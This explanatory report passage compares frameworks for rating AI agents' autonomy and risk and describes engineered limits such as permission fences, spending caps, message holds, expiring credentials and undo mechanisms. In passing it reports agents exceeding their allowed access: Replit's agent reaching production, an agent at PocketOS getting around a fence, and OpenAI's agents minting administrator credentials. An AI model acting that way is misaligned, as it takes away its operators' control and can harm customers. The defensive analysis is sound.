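Jim Reavis is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for the security of online computing services. His *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026) proposed six levels that deliberately echo J3016. At Level 1, a person approves every action, and at Level 2, a whole plan. At Level 3, the agent acts alone within set boundaries and asks for help beyond them.

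Reavis writes that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk. A Level 3 agent that takes easily reversible actions is less dangerous than one that makes payments. The alliance's risk assessment therefore scores autonomy alongside three other factors: how critical the system is, what the agent has permission to access, and its "impact radius".

His account of the vehicle levels is less careful. He admires J3016 partly because he thinks a Level 2 vehicle needs less rigorous validation than a Level 4 one. But SAE's levels don't set validation requirements, and NHTSA gave some Level 2 hazards the highest grade.

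Reavis leaves open whether one agent can have different levels for different actions. J3016 helps here because SAE assigns a level to a feature rather than a car. A company could likewise let an agent reply to customers by itself but require approval for refunds.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) instead combines the scope of an agent's tasks, the user's control and the agent's access to tools in a single level. Interface wants to help courts decide who is liable for harm, and it draws on British law, which shifts responsibility from a car's occupant to its developers once the car drives itself. Control is a sensible basis for deciding liability. But an agent that has full access to the web and asks permission before every click is hard to place on Interface's scale, because its access to tools would put it at a high level and the user's control would put it at a low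 one.

### Why one framework gives cars its highest scores

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on 12 properties. It illustrates the method with seven kinds of agent, including physical agents, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, and software agents that use outside tools. Four of the scores are directly relevant to how harm spreads.

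| Property | Physical agents | Tool-using agents | What a score of 3 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast radius | 3 | 2 | Enterprise-wide or public-facing |
| Reversibility | 3 | 2 | Irreversible or cascading |
| System reach | 1 | 3 | Access to other domains' or outsiders' systems |
| Data egress | 1 | 3 | Data can leave through several tools or external paths |

The top score for blast radius covers very different amounts of harm, which is mostly why the first two rows seem to contradict the idea that harm from vehicles is bounded while harm from software spreads. A car on a public street is "public-facing" and gets a 3, even though it can hit only the few people near it. A company-wide leak also gets a 3, whether it affects a thousand people or a million.

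The top score for reversibility covers both "irreversible" and "cascading" effects, although irreversible harm persists and cascading harm spreads. Nobody can undo a broken leg, but the injury doesn't spread to other people. A leaked key may let a stranger into one system after another, but its owner can revoke it.

The high scores for physical agents therefore fit the evidence from the Cruise crash, which permanently harmed a member of the public, and they reflect that bounded harm can be severe. The other two rows come closer to measuring how far an effect can spread through connected systems, and software agents score higher on them.

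The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Liu and colleagues assumed the riskiest level of autonomy for physical agents but chose a middling, supervised example of a tool-using agent. An agent that emails the public would also be public-facing and score 3 for blast radius. The scores are illustrations for typical uses rather than measurements of incidents. The framework's "persistence" score measures how long an agent keeps its memory, so lasting harm counts under reversibility.

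An agent goes into the high-risk tier if any property scores 3, so a serious danger counts even when the average score is low. The example decision-support system averages only 1.42, but it is high-risk because it handles regulated data. Physical and tool-using agents end up in the same tier, however, so a manager would learn more from the 12 scores than from the tier.

The framework also puts every agent at Feng and colleagues' Level 5 in the high-risk tier. The shop's unsupervised agent in a disconnected test folder would therefore need strict controls, although its worst mistake produces drafts that a programmer can delete. These controls would be excessive, but that error is safer than being too lenient with a dangerous agent.

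The rating of the example agent that makes purchases and payments is too lenient. The scoring rules give a 3 for "full transaction execution authority", but the agent scores 1 for its authority to act and 1 for reversibility. A 3 for authority would have moved it from medium to high risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different people may score the same agent differently.

### Limits that engineers can build in

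Rating an agent's reach doesn't reduce it. Reavis argues that a policy restricting an agent to development systems is meaningless if the agent can still access production, as Replit's agent could. Engineers can enforce a limit in software in several ways.

| Limit | What it mainly reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Reach | Someone has to work out what each task needs |
| Caps on recipients or spending | Reach | Large legitimate jobs take longer |
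| Delayed sending | Reach, if someone cancels in time | Every message arrives late |
| Short-lived credentials | Persistence | Programs have to keep obtaining new ones |
| Staged release | Reach and propagation | Most users wait for the new version |
| A tested undo | Persistence | Someone has to build and practise it for each action |

**Narrow permissions.** *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* distinguishes removing a tool from "fencing" it. A fence can limit what the tool acts on, for example to one folder, or the values it accepts, for example to addresses on a test list. The tool enforces the fence, so the fence works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. It fails if the agent finds another way to get access, as happened at PocketOS.

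*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Progent, a system that narrows an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them. This is sensible because an unnecessary permission may let the agent delete a database, whereas too tight a restriction may hold up a task. Permissions also need to suit where the agent runs. As Anthropic points out, an agent on a company laptop has access to different data than the same agent on a personal phone.

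Reavis gives the example of an agent that can approve expenses of up to $1,000 each. Without a limit on the total, it could approve 30 expenses of $900, or $27,000. A company therefore needs a cap on each expense and another on the daily total. If it runs ten agents, it also needs a cap on their combined spending.

A cap works even if nobody notices the error, which is its main advantage over supervision. It helps little when a single action can do the damage. For example, an agent limited to one email a day can still attach the whole customer database to it.

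**Delayed sending.** Holding a message gives people time to cancel it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes a stricter version, "write staging", in which the agent creates a draft and the official record changes only when someone commits the draft. Unlike a held email, a staged draft doesn't go out if nobody reviews it. Write staging can stall work, and people may start approving drafts without reading them.

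The public body in the paper's example dropped its fixed approval step once its sorting software became accurate enough. It kept human review only for documents that the software sorted with low confidence. That saves work, but it lets through any mistake the software makes with high confidence.

**Short-lived credentials.** In the earlier example, the agent published a key to 200,000 customer records, and nine minutes later a stranger began copying them at 10,000 an hour. If the key had expired 15 minutes after publication, the stranger would have had six minutes of access and could have copied about 1,000 records. A one-hour key would have left time to create the second account, which would have kept working after the key expired.

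Credential expiry therefore protects better against intruders who arrive late than against those who act fast. It also fails if an intruder can obtain replacement credentials. For example, OpenAI's agents could create new administrator credentials for its software store because they had the underlying key.

**Staged release.** A company can send new software to a small group first and continue only if nothing goes wrong. The group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fault crashes one computer in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one crash in a group of 1,000 is

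1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 5,000 computers, the chance rises to about 99%. But a package that quietly copies passwords might cause no crash and pass through every stage. When the update fixes a security weakness, waiting also leaves the computers at the back of the queue vulnerable for longer.

### How an agent can undo an action

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own context, meaning what it has read and concluded, from the changes it has made in the outside world. An action *a* is reversible if there is a second action, *a*⁻¹, that restores the world to its earlier state:

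*a*, then *a*⁻¹ = no change

Renaming a file meets this definition because the agent can restore the old name, but sending an email doesn't. Actions that leave the world unchanged never need undoing, and the paper puts them in a separate class.

According to *Revisable by Design*, the tools determine how much of a task is reversible, so a developer can know this before the task begins. This helps with planning, but it assumes that the developer knows all the tools and has classified them correctly. A search can count as leaving the world unchanged even if the search terms give away a secret. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) explicitly considers disclosure when it classifies each use of a tool. It also notes a weakness in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Tools can carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but under the standard, developers should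 not trust labels from an untrusted source.

When an action has no exact inverse, a *compensating action* may repair most of the damage, as a refund does after a mistaken payment. In 1987, the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described a way to organise such repairs. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a hire car. It cancels the hotel and then the flight, working backwards through its completed steps. The traveller may still have to pay a cancellation fee.

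*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to AI agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions while it plans the work. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions and has a separate agent to reverse them. POLAR itself works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a person can inspect them before approving the action. But it checks them against its information about the current situation and doesn't fully simulate the situation after the action, so a recovery plan that looks sound at approval may fail later.

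Undoing an action can also go wrong when the agent doesn't know what happened. If an agent pays a supplier and the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives, trying again may pay the supplier twice. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that checking for the payment may be inconclusive, because the first request could still be on its way. One remedy is to give both requests the same unique number, so that a payment service that recognises the number ignores the second request.

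Restoring an earlier state creates a similar risk. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's context and working environment to the same point and gives the agent information from the failed attempt, which should help it avoid repeating the mistake. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that a restored agent can repeat outside actions, such as sending an email, unless the system has recorded which ones have already taken effect.

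There is little evidence on how often any of this works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and retain information over time, found rollback in only 27 of 435 works (about 6%), and none measured recovery. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* describes UndoBench, a test that runs tasks both normally and with a fault to distinguish agents that can't do the task from agents that can't recover.

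Testers also have to check each step the agent took, because the final record would look right even if the agent had emailed a customer twice before correctly marking her as "informed". A company that relies on an undo should therefore rehearse it on its own systems and check the logs for duplicates.

### Fifty emails an hour with a 30-minute hold

Suppose the shop limits its agent to 50 emails an hour and holds each one for 30 minutes. An employee checks the outgoing mail once an hour. The answer to how many faulty emails can leave before she steps in depends on several assumptions:

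- The agent begins to make the error immediately after a check.
- It can queue its 50 emails at once and may queue no more than 50 in any 60-minute period.
- Each email has one recipient.
- The employee recognises the error at the next check and immediately cancels everything in the queue.
- The agent can't change the limits or send mail another way.

At most 50 faulty emails can go out before the employee finds out. In the worst case, the agent queues all 50 one minute after the check, they go out 31 minutes after the check, and the employee finds out 29 minutes later.

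The hold does not reduce this worst case, because the hourly cap alone would limit the number to 50. It does help if the agent sends emails steadily, at one every 72 seconds. Only the 25 emails from the first half-hour then go out before the next check, compared with 50 without the hold. If the error instead begins at a random moment between checks, the hold lowers the average from 25 emails to about six.

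The result changes considerably with the assumptions.

| Change to the worst case | Most emails that can leave |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| The cap resets on the hour instead of covering any 60 minutes | 100 |
| The employee misses one check | 100 |
| Nobody checks from 5 pm on Friday to 9 am on Monday | 3,200 |
| Each email can have 100 recipients | 50, reaching 5,000 people |
| The hold lasts 70 minutes and the employee needs ten minutes to act | 0 |

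The cap that resets on the hour fails if a check happens at, say, 10:40. The agent can queue 50 emails at 10:41 and another 50 at 11:00, and all 100 go out before the next check at 11:40.

The hold will stop every faulty email only if it lasts at least as long as the gap between checks plus the time the employee needs to act. The shop could lengthen the hold to 70 minutes, which would delay every reply to a customer. Or it could keep the 30-minute hold and have someone check every 20 minutes, which would triple the number of checks.

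Neither limit affects what happens after the agent sends an email. If a false claim has a reproduction number of 0.5, 50 emails eventually mislead about 100 people.

The cap would also slow the shop's ordinary work. A newsletter to all 40,000 customers would take 800 hours, or more than a month, so the shop would probably exempt newsletters. But that would remove the cap from the messages in which a mistake affects the most people. A staged release would be a better compromise. The agent would send the newsletter to 50 customers first, and send the rest only after the employee had read it.
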